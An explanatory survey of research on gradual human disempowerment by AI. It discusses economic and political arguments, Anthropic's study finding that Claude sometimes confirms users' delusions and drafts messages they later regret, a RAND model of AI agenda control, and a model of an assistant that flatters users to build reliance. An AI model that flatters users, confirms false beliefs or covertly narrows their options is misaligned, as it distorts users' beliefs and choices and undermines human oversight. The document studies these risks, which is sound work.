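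- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make; and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from people; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; and how well AI models can persuade people or invent new ideologies.
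- **States:** the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; and how far democratic methods still change what governments do.
- **Links between them:** AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, and early signs of harmful feedback loops.

Some of these would be hard to interpret. Laws were complicated long before AI, and a company could let AI make most of its decisions while its owners still got what they wanted. The paper lists how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

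To slow the process, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. Following them means giving up some economic value, so companies will have a reason to get around them, and a country that adopts them alone may lose power to countries that don't.

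They also want to give people more influence through faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. They do not assume that more democracy is always better, because a direct democracy might be more exposed to harmful cultural change. They suggest conditional prediction markets too, where people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a given policy. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (Ngo, 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that prediction markets could be used for bribery. Someone who wanted a policy could put money into a market on which day an official will announce it. The official could then choose the day, bet on it and collect what amounts to an anonymous bribe. Prediction markets meant to help people steer institutions could therefore also give rich companies another way to steer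 them.

The longest-term proposal is "ecosystem alignment", meaning research on how to keep a society of people, institutions and AI systems working for people. Kulveit and colleagues admit they have no compelling picture of what success would look like, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They still believe people can intervene now.

### Why the loss might be permanent

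*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says claim 6 would have to establish permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Heavy dependence on AI is not enough. On this definition, people who let AI run a power grid or a tax office have lost nothing essential as long as they can still challenge its decisions and change the arrangement.

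Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose the means of recovery, such as strikes and revolts. People might not recognise the harm in time, because AI would produce most of the media through which they saw it. These arguments add to the reasons Clarke gave in 2020 that bad proxies might become impossible to remove.

Many groups that lost power have later regained it. Dozens of colonised peoples regained self-government after 1945, some after more than a century of foreign rule. But they could refuse to work and make occupation expensive, so their recovery is limited evidence about whether people could regain power in a world where machines do both the work and the policing.

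People might also forget how to run things themselves. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have. In the model, a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. As a simpler illustration, if practice increases a skill by 10% a year, people who have kept half of it recover fully in about 7 years, those who have kept 1% in about 48, and those who have kept 0.001% in about 121.

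Under such a rule, nobody could ever recover from zero, yet people first developed every skill without a teacher. Books and recordings should make relearning faster. *The enrichment paradox* acknowledges that the evidence supports its rates of decay for unused skills but not the threshold beyond which recovery becomes very slow. It recommends regular practice without AI, and cites American aviation regulators' advice that pilots fly manually more often.

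Some people may not see a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe. In a January 2025 comment on Kulveit and colleagues' announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that aristocrats lost influence in the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. The comparison is less comforting for humanity as a whole, since the aristocrats lost influence only to other people.

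### How AI systems could come to control wealth

Tom Davidson, who had reviewed the principal-agent literature with Alexis Carlier in 2020, thought the economic argument lacked a crucial step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), which he described as very rough notes, he accepted that people might stop earning wages but argued that all income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition would not force them to give up ownership, because an owner can tell her AI systems to make as much money as possible without consulting her and still keep the profits.

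Davidson also considered a world where AI systems earn wages. Since companies can quickly make more copies, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, leaving the systems with nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the surplus. Commenters on Kulveit's *Shell Games and Flinches* added that AI systems with strong legal rights would cost more to use, so companies have little reason to ask for such rights.

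The argument about wages is not conclusive. One of Davidson's critics observed that the same reasoning would also prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their profits down too. But some companies do earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage.

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that money collected in someone's name may not be under that person's control. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends what it collects. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, so the same government failure would do much more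 damage if everyone lived like the pensioner.

Ngo's essay bears on this dispute, though it does not discuss it. Ngo describes autonomy as the ability to survive and carry out one's plans even when others turn hostile. He thinks economists pay too much attention to ordinary conditions, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. His example is American trade with China, which made goods cheaper but left even US military supply chains dependent on Chinese production. Similarly, shareholders could live well for decades on the profits of automated companies. If the government then refused to protect their shares, and neither it nor the companies needed the shareholders for anything, the shareholders would have no way to force it to.

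A more direct mechanism came up late in the exchange with Davidson. A person's spending on herself is easy to tell apart from a company's spending on production, but an AI system that runs a company could blur the two. It could build more data centres than its owners need and record them as investment. It would own nothing and pay no extra tax, yet more of the economy would serve its purposes. Davidson called this distinctive and interesting. The mechanism works only if the system's aims differ from its owners' and the owners can't tell.

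People might also hand over influence long before AI systems run companies by themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and that these teams could win by being more efficient even if their work no longer reflected human values.

### Whether honest advisers would prevent it

If researchers solve alignment, leaders could ask their AI advisers where events are heading. Like Shulman in the debate over Critch's story, Davidson expected the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states to heed any warning and strike a bargain. He added that they would deal with each other repeatedly, and people who do so can often sustain an agreement by punishing whoever breaks it.

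The replies gave several reasons why the leaders might fail anyway:

- Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones.
- Even if everyone would gain from an agreement, there may be no obviously fair way to divide the gains, and the negotiators may never settle.
- Some leaders might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over. Each such deal puts pressure on rivals to accept a similar one.

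Davidson added that before two countries could trust each other's AI systems to keep a promise, each would want to inspect the other's code and training data. But neither would let in an inspector that might pass its secrets to the other side, and an AI inspector would need inspecting first.

Six months earlier, Kulveit had questioned the assumption behind the objection. People who expect future AI to solve the problem tend to imagine a faithful assistant that works for them personally. He expects the most capable systems to come from powerful companies and governments, whose interests will influence what those systems are aligned to. He also expects that by then, weaker AI systems will have changed these institutions and made people less important to them.

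His co-author David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocrats who lost out in the industrial revolution did so even though they had political connections and could see what was happening. He added that kings also went from absolute power to ceremonial roles. A reader of Davidson's post objected that the kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up the rest of their power after seeing what happened to those who resisted. The reader thought the comparison would hold only if AI systems overthrew some governments by force, and that this is the older takeover scenario.

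The same reader found a better parallel in culture. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because he was wittier than anyone who defended the monarchy, and some aristocrats came to agree with writers who wanted to limit their power. Popular AI writers could likewise persuade people to give AI more control. But in an economy with unlimited talent, supporters of human control could probably produce equally entertaining work with 1% of the total budget, an option the aristocrats didn't have.

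Honest advisers would help more against absolute than relative disempowerment. A leader who learns that she will die or lose everything has a strong reason to act, while a selfish politician who is warned that humanity will be comfortable but control only a small part of its future has little reason to make sacrifices today.

### Power concentration and misalignment

Davidson thought the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment were really cases of either extreme power concentration, where a small group of people ends up with nearly all the power, or AI misalignment. He granted that all humans could be disempowered even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guessed that this was about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He therefore saw gradual disempowerment as a useful way of thinking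 about those two risks rather than as a third risk of similar importance.

The blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (Mowshowitz, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if each system is aligned with its user and developer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy was more hopeful about technical solutions and mentioned corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it.

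Much of this disagreement comes from what "aligned" means. In his comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit used the word for a system that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He agreed that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant acting on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Even on Kulveit's weaker definition, Davidson was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

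The definition matters for governments. If a state's AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to a president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials would not notice the first problem and change the systems' goals. It is a good question, because corrigible systems would let them. Officials who had relied on the systems for every decision might not know what to change, but that is a weaker claim than saying they could not change the goals.

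Another co-author of the paper told Davidson that he was setting too high a standard, because a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup. This co-author worried mainly that safe systems would perform much worse than unsafe ones, so that competition would stop companies from using a solution to alignment even if researchers found one. Here the co-author concedes part of Davidson's point, since the systems in use would then be misaligned.

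Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and systems that don't seek power but use over 99% of what they produce for ends no human values. In this scenario, people who profit from these systems adopt beliefs that excuse them. Companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and customers prefer to hear that all is well. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected and called it a coherent threat that involves misalignment without power-seeking. He still doubted that such systems would stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of fast AI researchers could be working on the problem.

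Whether people's influence passes to machines or to a few hundred owners matters mostly for prevention. Laws and security measures against coups would not help if the owners gained power without a coup, only because everyone else had become unnecessary. Kulveit thinks the gradual process also makes coups more likely, so the two risks could occur together.

### Public resistance

Davidson argued for leaving most of the work until later, because gradual change should give people time to respond. People will understand the problem better once it has begun, and AI could help them solve it. A coup, by contrast, may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone notices it. His argument is weaker if the first stages remove people's means of responding, as in the loop in which profits lead to weaker regulation.

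In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. He argues that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, as if *b* in the calculation above were zero, and largely leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and institutions.

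This is a fair criticism of the emphasis, though Kulveit and colleagues do explain why regulation, protest and revolt might each fail. Jedlička's historical cases partly support their argument. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but admits that the direct effects were often short-lived. The British government used troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. His more successful example is the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won rules on the use of AI. The studios still needed writers, which suggests that resistance works best early.

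Jedlička thinks resistance might come early. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people cause because they expect AI to transform the world. They might stop or redirect the technology before it does, so forecasting disempowerment could help prevent it. He does not predict that resistance will win. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and gradual disempowerment could also continue quietly for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He accepts that people could lose control permanently, even while living peacefully alongside AI.

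### Comparison with Christiano and Critch

Kulveit was frustrated that readers treated his argument as a retelling of Christiano's story or as a general point about multipolar scenarios. The three accounts have similar outcomes, in which people are still present but no longer in charge, or eventually die. They differ more in their causes and remedies.

| | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
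|---|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Institutions use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure | Competition rewards companies that remove people from their operations | Institutions stop needing people, and each one's decline weakens the others |
| Must AI systems be misaligned? | Yes, because nobody can train them to pursue what people really want | To some degree: small errors add up, and owners fail to agree on correcting them | No, if "aligned" means doing what the developer or user wants |
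| What would stop it | Solving intent alignment, or enough time to correct the mistakes | Less competitive pressure, or a largely complete solution to alignment | No known plan; limits on AI and stronger human influence might slow it |

The answers about misalignment are the least settled. A commenter on Davidson's post asked Kulveit whether the systems in Christiano's stories were any less aligned than his own definition requires. A police algorithm that lowers complaints does roughly what its developer asked for, so Part I of Christiano's story may need less misalignment than he thought. Davidson thought the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment was similar to Christiano's, with perhaps somewhat better alignment.

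Much of the 2025 argument was therefore old. Bostrom had written in 2002 that competition might slowly erode human values. Dafoe had the same worry in 2018, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that one of Critch and Russell's categories matches theirs. Their paper added a general explanation of why institutions serve people now, and the argument that a remedy in one area (the economy, culture or the state) could weaken the others.

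The three accounts differ most clearly if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The institutions Christiano describes could then ask for safety instead of fewer reported crimes. The companies Critch describes could agree to slow down, and their machines would operate within the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry, because the companies and governments that owned the most powerful systems would need everyone else less and less.

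## Measuring and modelling disempowerment

Until 2026, people who argued about gradual disempowerment had hardly any data. Nobody had counted how often people let an AI system think or decide for them, and it was unclear how to tell whether a committee or a government had lost control to one. In January 2026, researchers published a study of 1.5 million real conversations with an AI assistant. Two mathematical models followed, one about groups that make decisions together and the other about a single person who takes advice.

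### Situational disempowerment

Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote *Who's in Charge?* with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had both worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They studied Anthropic's own assistant, Claude. For privacy reasons they could analyse only single conversations, which reveal little about a person's income or political power, so they measured something narrower. In their terms, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

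- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- her value judgments are not authentically her own, or
- her actions do not fit her values.

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Talking to an AI assistant might leave her believing that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might push her, without her noticing, into ranking jobs above nature when she would normally do the opposite. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but ask the assistant to write her public comment and submit it even though it does not express her view.

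Losing a skill does not by itself count as situational disempowerment. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver is no less empowered. Deferring to someone does not count either, unless it leads to false beliefs, values that are not one's own, or actions that don't fit one's values. The definition also leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues feared, because a worker whom employers no longer need is not situationally disempowered if she understands why.

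Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, even if she never abuses her position. They counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained some sign of it, such as the user having acted on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

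### How the researchers classified conversations

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations chosen at random from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions, scoring each of the three as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so nobody had to read the originals.

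To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level as the human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though two raters picking at random among the four levels would come within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

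These tests cannot show how many of the rare severe cases are real. Opus found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those it rated. If it gave that rating by mistake to one in every 200 conversations, almost half of these cases would be errors. Fifty conversations are far too few to detect such a low error rate. Sharma and colleagues warned against treating their figures as precise.

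### What they found

Anthropic reported the most common severe rate as roughly 1 in 1,300 when it announced the study, and the news site The Decoder listed all three:

| Potential for | A severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
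| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted actions are the most common category when moderate cases are included. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted actions, compared with 7,883 for value judgments and 7,200 for beliefs. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs, if it behaved like Claude and had similar users.

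About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on healthcare and about 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

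When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it more often did so by agreeing with what they already suspected, and seldom by inventing falsehoods. It wrote "CONFIRMED" to people who thought relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and they built further theories on its answer. In personal matters it wrote whole messages, sometimes with instructions on when to send them, and users seemed to copy them word for word. Users usually asked for this help and rarely argued with the result.

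The researchers found signs of actual disempowerment involving beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and involving actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users who had sent Claude's messages to a partner or relative came back to say they had regretted it immediately. Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, presumably because they still held it. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to tell an assistant that its advice went wrong. The researchers found no actual cases involving value judgments, but people who slowly absorb another party's values may never notice the change.

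The study does not compare its findings with life before AI assistants. Someone who asks Claude how to answer an ex-partner might otherwise have asked a friend, who might also have called the ex-partner a narcissist and dictated the reply. The study also covers only one company's product, and other assistants behave differently and attract different users. Anthropic was studying its own product with its own models, but the researchers published their classifier instructions so that others could repeat the work elsewhere.

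#### The trend and the users' ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

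The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who give feedback may also have changed, because as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. Conversations did shift towards riskier topics, but this cannot fully explain the rise because the rates rose within those topics too.

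Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had actually come to believe something false. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, and often said so, received a much lower proportion than average. A thumbs up is therefore a proxy in Christiano's sense, because it measures how satisfied people are now and can miss harm they have not noticed.

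Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people like and then use its scores to train the assistant. If the preference model had learned to favour disempowering answers, as users did, training would make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers. For each prompt, they used it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the rest, so the preference model neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it.

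### From one person to a society

Sharma and colleagues describe two ways many small distortions could add up. When a person makes choices based on false beliefs or values that are not her own, each choice affects the situations she faces next, and over the years she may end up with a life she would not have chosen. In a society, the distortions would spread if human-AI teams affected by them outcompeted people working alone.

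They do not claim to have observed either process. They also accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. The rate of situational disempowerment in conversations would therefore neither confirm nor refute the 2025 argument.

A measure of society's influence would have to include how similar AI advice is, as well as how many people follow it. Suppose 10,000 people in an electorate of 10 million let an AI assistant choose their vote. If its choices are random, their votes almost cancel out and leave one candidate ahead by around 100. If it recommends the same candidate to all of them, that candidate gains a 10,000-vote lead, enough to decide an election that would otherwise be won by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The number of disempowered voters is the same in both cases. The similarity of the advice matters more when millions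 of people use the same few models.

Individual reliance can also affect what a society knows. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which people who get good answers from AI make less effort to learn, and that effort maintains the general knowledge everyone shares. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and the stock of shared knowledge has a tipping point. This can happen without anyone believing anything false or acting against their values, so a study like that of Sharma and colleagues would miss it.

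### Decisive coalitions in the RAND model

In April 2026, RAND, an American policy research institute, published Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive for a choice if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

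They describe three ways people can lose control of decisions. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In agenda control, AI systems influence which options people can choose from.

#### A committee vote

In an invented example, five councillors decide by majority vote what to do with an empty school. Any three can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions of three.

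If the council automates some of its work and abolishes two seats, any two of the remaining three councillors can decide. This is disenfranchisement, which can be measured by the drop in the size of the minimal coalitions from three people to two.

If the council gives seats to AI systems instead, a minimal coalition still has three members. Only its composition changes:

| AI seats out of five | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
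|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

If two members of a five-member council are AI systems, the three human councillors can still decide without them by all agreeing. If a third AI system replaces a councillor, the two remaining humans always need at least one AI system's vote, while the three AI systems can decide without the humans if they all agree.

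To illustrate agenda control, suppose all five councillors keep their seats and an AI system only prepares a shortlist of two options. Two councillors rank the options clinic, flats, park; two rank them flats, park, clinic; and one ranks them park, clinic, flats. In head-to-head votes, the clinic beats flats by 3 to 2, flats beat the park by 4 to 1, and the park beats the clinic by 3 to 2. The system can therefore decide which option wins by choosing which one to leave out, although it has no vote.

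To detect agenda control, an auditor would have to list the options before the system removed any, then check whether the councillors could still get one that they all preferred. If she looked only at the final vote, the five councillors would appear to be fully in charge. A human clerk could manipulate a shortlist in the same way, and councils can protect themselves by letting members add options. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a June 2026 RAND interview, Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

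#### The end state and the proposed indicators

The model has a formal end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux want to measure how far an institution is from this state, which they treat as the point where the loss becomes irreversible. But the number of coalitions is not enough to identify a loss of human control, because a five-person committee that acts only unanimously also has a single minimal coalition, consisting of all five members. An auditor would also have to know who belongs to the remaining coalition and whether anyone outside it could ever change the rules.

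The mathematics cannot supply these facts. A ministry's written procedures might require three officials to approve every decision, although all three have approved whatever the software suggested for years. In the interview, Boudreaux suggested some signs that would be easier to observe:

- how often people override an AI system's recommendations,
- how much time they have to decide, and
- whether the system handles one task or many.

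He was most interested in how these change over time, because thousands of individually sensible decisions to delegate can leave no human really deciding anything.

A falling override rate could simply mean that the AI has improved. Suppose a system makes 5 mistakes in 100 recommendations and officials override all 5. If a better system makes only 1 mistake in 100 and they still catch it, the override rate falls from 5% to 1%, even though the officials are as alert as before. The rate would also fall to 1% if the system still made 5 mistakes but officials caught only 1. A more informative test would be to insert a few deliberate errors and count how many the officials catch, as airport security services do with fake weapons in luggage.

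Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, such as those about military force or critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people. In June, RAND was developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could run on each new AI model. Existing tests assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but not how human decision-making changes when an organisation adopts the model.

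### Losing control through advice

A person can also lose control to a system that can only talk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) modelled how her apparent protection, the ability to ignore the system, could wear away over a long relationship.

Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions might check them at first. They are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows every turn and could not find the way alone. Oberman calls the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice *ε*. It changes in each round of the conversation according to

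*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ),

where *η* is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades.

The assistant's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance, because people who already trust an assistant question it less. In each round the assistant can give the most useful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance by being more engaging or flattering. This second kind of answer loses some approval now but gains a little in every later round, so whether it increases total approval depends on how long the relationship lasts.

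In Oberman's numerical example, reliance starts at zero and does not fade. A flattering answer lowers approval by 0.1 units and adds 0.01 to reliance, which then raises approval by 0.01 units in each later round. Approval one round later counts 95% as much as approval now. If the assistant's memory is wiped after 15 rounds, the later gains add up to about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds they add up to about 0.102, so an assistant that maximised approval would start to build reliance.

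These sums are correct, but the difference between 15 and 16 rounds is smaller than it sounds. In the longer conversation, the assistant benefits from giving only one flattering answer, and afterwards the user follows its advice just 1% of the time. The effect becomes serious if nobody ever wipes the memory. The same assistant would then flatter the user for 64 rounds, until she followed its advice about 47% of the time. But if her reliance faded by 5% a round, the assistant would never benefit from flattering her.

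The model is most useful for judging safety checks. A developer might establish before release that users rarely follow an assistant blindly, but their conversations with it can change how often they do. Oberman shows that a limit on influence that the conversation cannot alter would restrict how much control the user loses from then on. Wiping the assistant's memory often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice the user had already followed, and both would make the assistant less useful.

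The proof that greater reliance weakens the user assumes that the assistant can recommend anything she could do herself, which is reasonable for a chatbot. A more serious simplification is that she either obeys the assistant or does what she would have done anyway. A real driver might instead guess from an odd recommendation that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third road. The link between reliance and approval is also an assumption. The high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are consistent with it, but they do not show that a user rates the same answer more highly as she becomes more dependent.

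Oberman's guarantees apply to one relationship at a time. They do not extend to a whole society, because the officials who would set a limit on AI's influence use AI too.

### What a society-wide measure would need

A measure of disempowerment for a whole society would have to capture whether people's wishes still change what happens. Suppose AI handles every claim at a benefits office. Voters elect a government that promises to treat sick claimants more generously, and the minister signs new rules. Researchers could check whether the office's decisions change and how long that takes. If the decisions stay the same, the minister has formal authority without effective influence. Researchers would need a comparison from before AI, since ministers have always struggled to get offices to do what they want.

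They would also need to follow the same people through different parts of society, because workers who lose bargaining power may gain political power or lose both. A count of decisions made by humans would not be enough, because it would be just as high if a few hundred owners made all of them. A measure that treated each company or office separately would not capture the risk of one faulty or biased model advising most of them.

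Finally, the measure would need separate figures for how much influence people have now and how likely they are to keep it or get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a number between 0 and 1 for current influence and a separate probability for preserving or restoring it. If a country let AI run its benefits office for a year but kept its trained staff, people would have little influence over claims that year but a good chance of regaining it. If a country's officials still made most decisions but it had dismissed everyone able to work without AI, people could have more influence now but a lower chance of keeping it or getting it back.

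Researchers can observe some of people's current influence, but they can only estimate the chance that people could regain influence they have lost. An office could run without AI for a week to test whether its staff can still do their jobs without it, but this would not show whether the people or systems in control would give up their power if asked.

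## Who worked on structural AI risk

In 2019, the people writing about structural AI risk were political scientists connected with Oxford. In 2026, the researchers who measured and modelled disempowerment worked mostly at an AI company and a policy institute. Two early texts make claims about who was missing from the field, and later author lists and workshop programmes provide a rough check on those claims.

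Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion of AI policy. They added that greater demand for such people would not help without a greater supply, and that the newcomers would have to work closely with technical experts.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch described a gap that the additional historians Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted would not fill. He thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences were already finding most of the risks that do not depend on any particular agent, but that technical work on those risks was missing. He worried about the "near-disjointness" of researchers who thought in technical terms about existential risk and those who thought in technical terms about agent-agnostic phenomena, such as the alliances and tragedies of the commons that appear when many AI systems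 learn together.

### The authors of the main texts

| Year | Text by | Authors' institutions | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Yale, Georgetown, Oxford | Political science |
| 2019 | Christiano | OpenAI | AI alignment |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger | University of California, Berkeley; Mila | AI research |
| 2023 | Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Machine learning |
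| 2024 | Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon by 2025 | Philosophy |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | Charles University, Telic Research, ARIA, AI Objectives Institute, Metaculus, Mila, University of Toronto | Machine learning, complex systems, philosophy |
| 2026 | Sharma, McCain and colleagues | Anthropic, with two authors of the 2025 paper | AI research |
| 2026 | Moon and Boudreaux | RAND | Policy research |

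After the *Lawfare* article, alignment researchers wrote most of the influential texts for several years. Krueger is the main link between that period and the next, because he co-wrote ARCHES in 2020 and *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025.

The 2025 paper has six authors, who listed seven affiliations between them. These include universities in Prague, Montreal and Toronto, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. None is a department of economics, political science or sociology, although the paper is about the economy, culture and states. It draws on those fields through citations. The paper compares AI revenue with oil revenue without mentioning that political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less responsive. A co-author from that field would probably have insisted on including this.

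### Recruits from other fields

In December 2021 Nora Ammann, later one of those six authors, and a colleague announced a summer fellowship called PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. They invited sociologists, political economists and legal theorists, along with ecologists, neuroscientists and physicists, to spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project with an experienced alignment researcher. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, gave the fellowship a grant.

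The fellowship was set up to make AI systems safer by using what these fields know about intelligent behaviour, not to study structural risk. A neuroscientist could contribute without thinking about competition between companies. After the first summer, the organisers were more confident that they could attract strong candidates from outside computer science. But PIBBSS admitted to "important room for improvement" in reaching the conceptual social sciences, which were close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked for.

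Some people had doubted that scholars from such varied fields would commit to alignment research. The organisers reported early evidence that they might, and PIBBSS later reported that alumni of the first two summers had gone on to do alignment research at OpenAI, Anthropic and universities. This was a success by the fellowship's own standard, but those recruits joining the alignment field did not by itself get sociology departments to work on the subject.

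#### The Prague group

Other alumni joined the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak launched at Charles University in Prague in June 2022. Kulveit has a doctorate in physics and had worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*. The group's host is a small institute whose staff include physicists, evolutionary biologists and cultural anthropologists.

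ACS started from what it called alignment interfaces, the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI system, a company and its employees, or a government and its citizens. Most researchers study only one interface. A typical plan is to align the first powerful AI system with its creators and trust it to solve political problems afterwards. Kulveit and Gavenčiak expected the problems at different interfaces to affect each other much more than this plan assumes. For example, developers might succeed in aligning a narrow system that is very good at persuading people, and its use would then change the politics that shapes AI governance.

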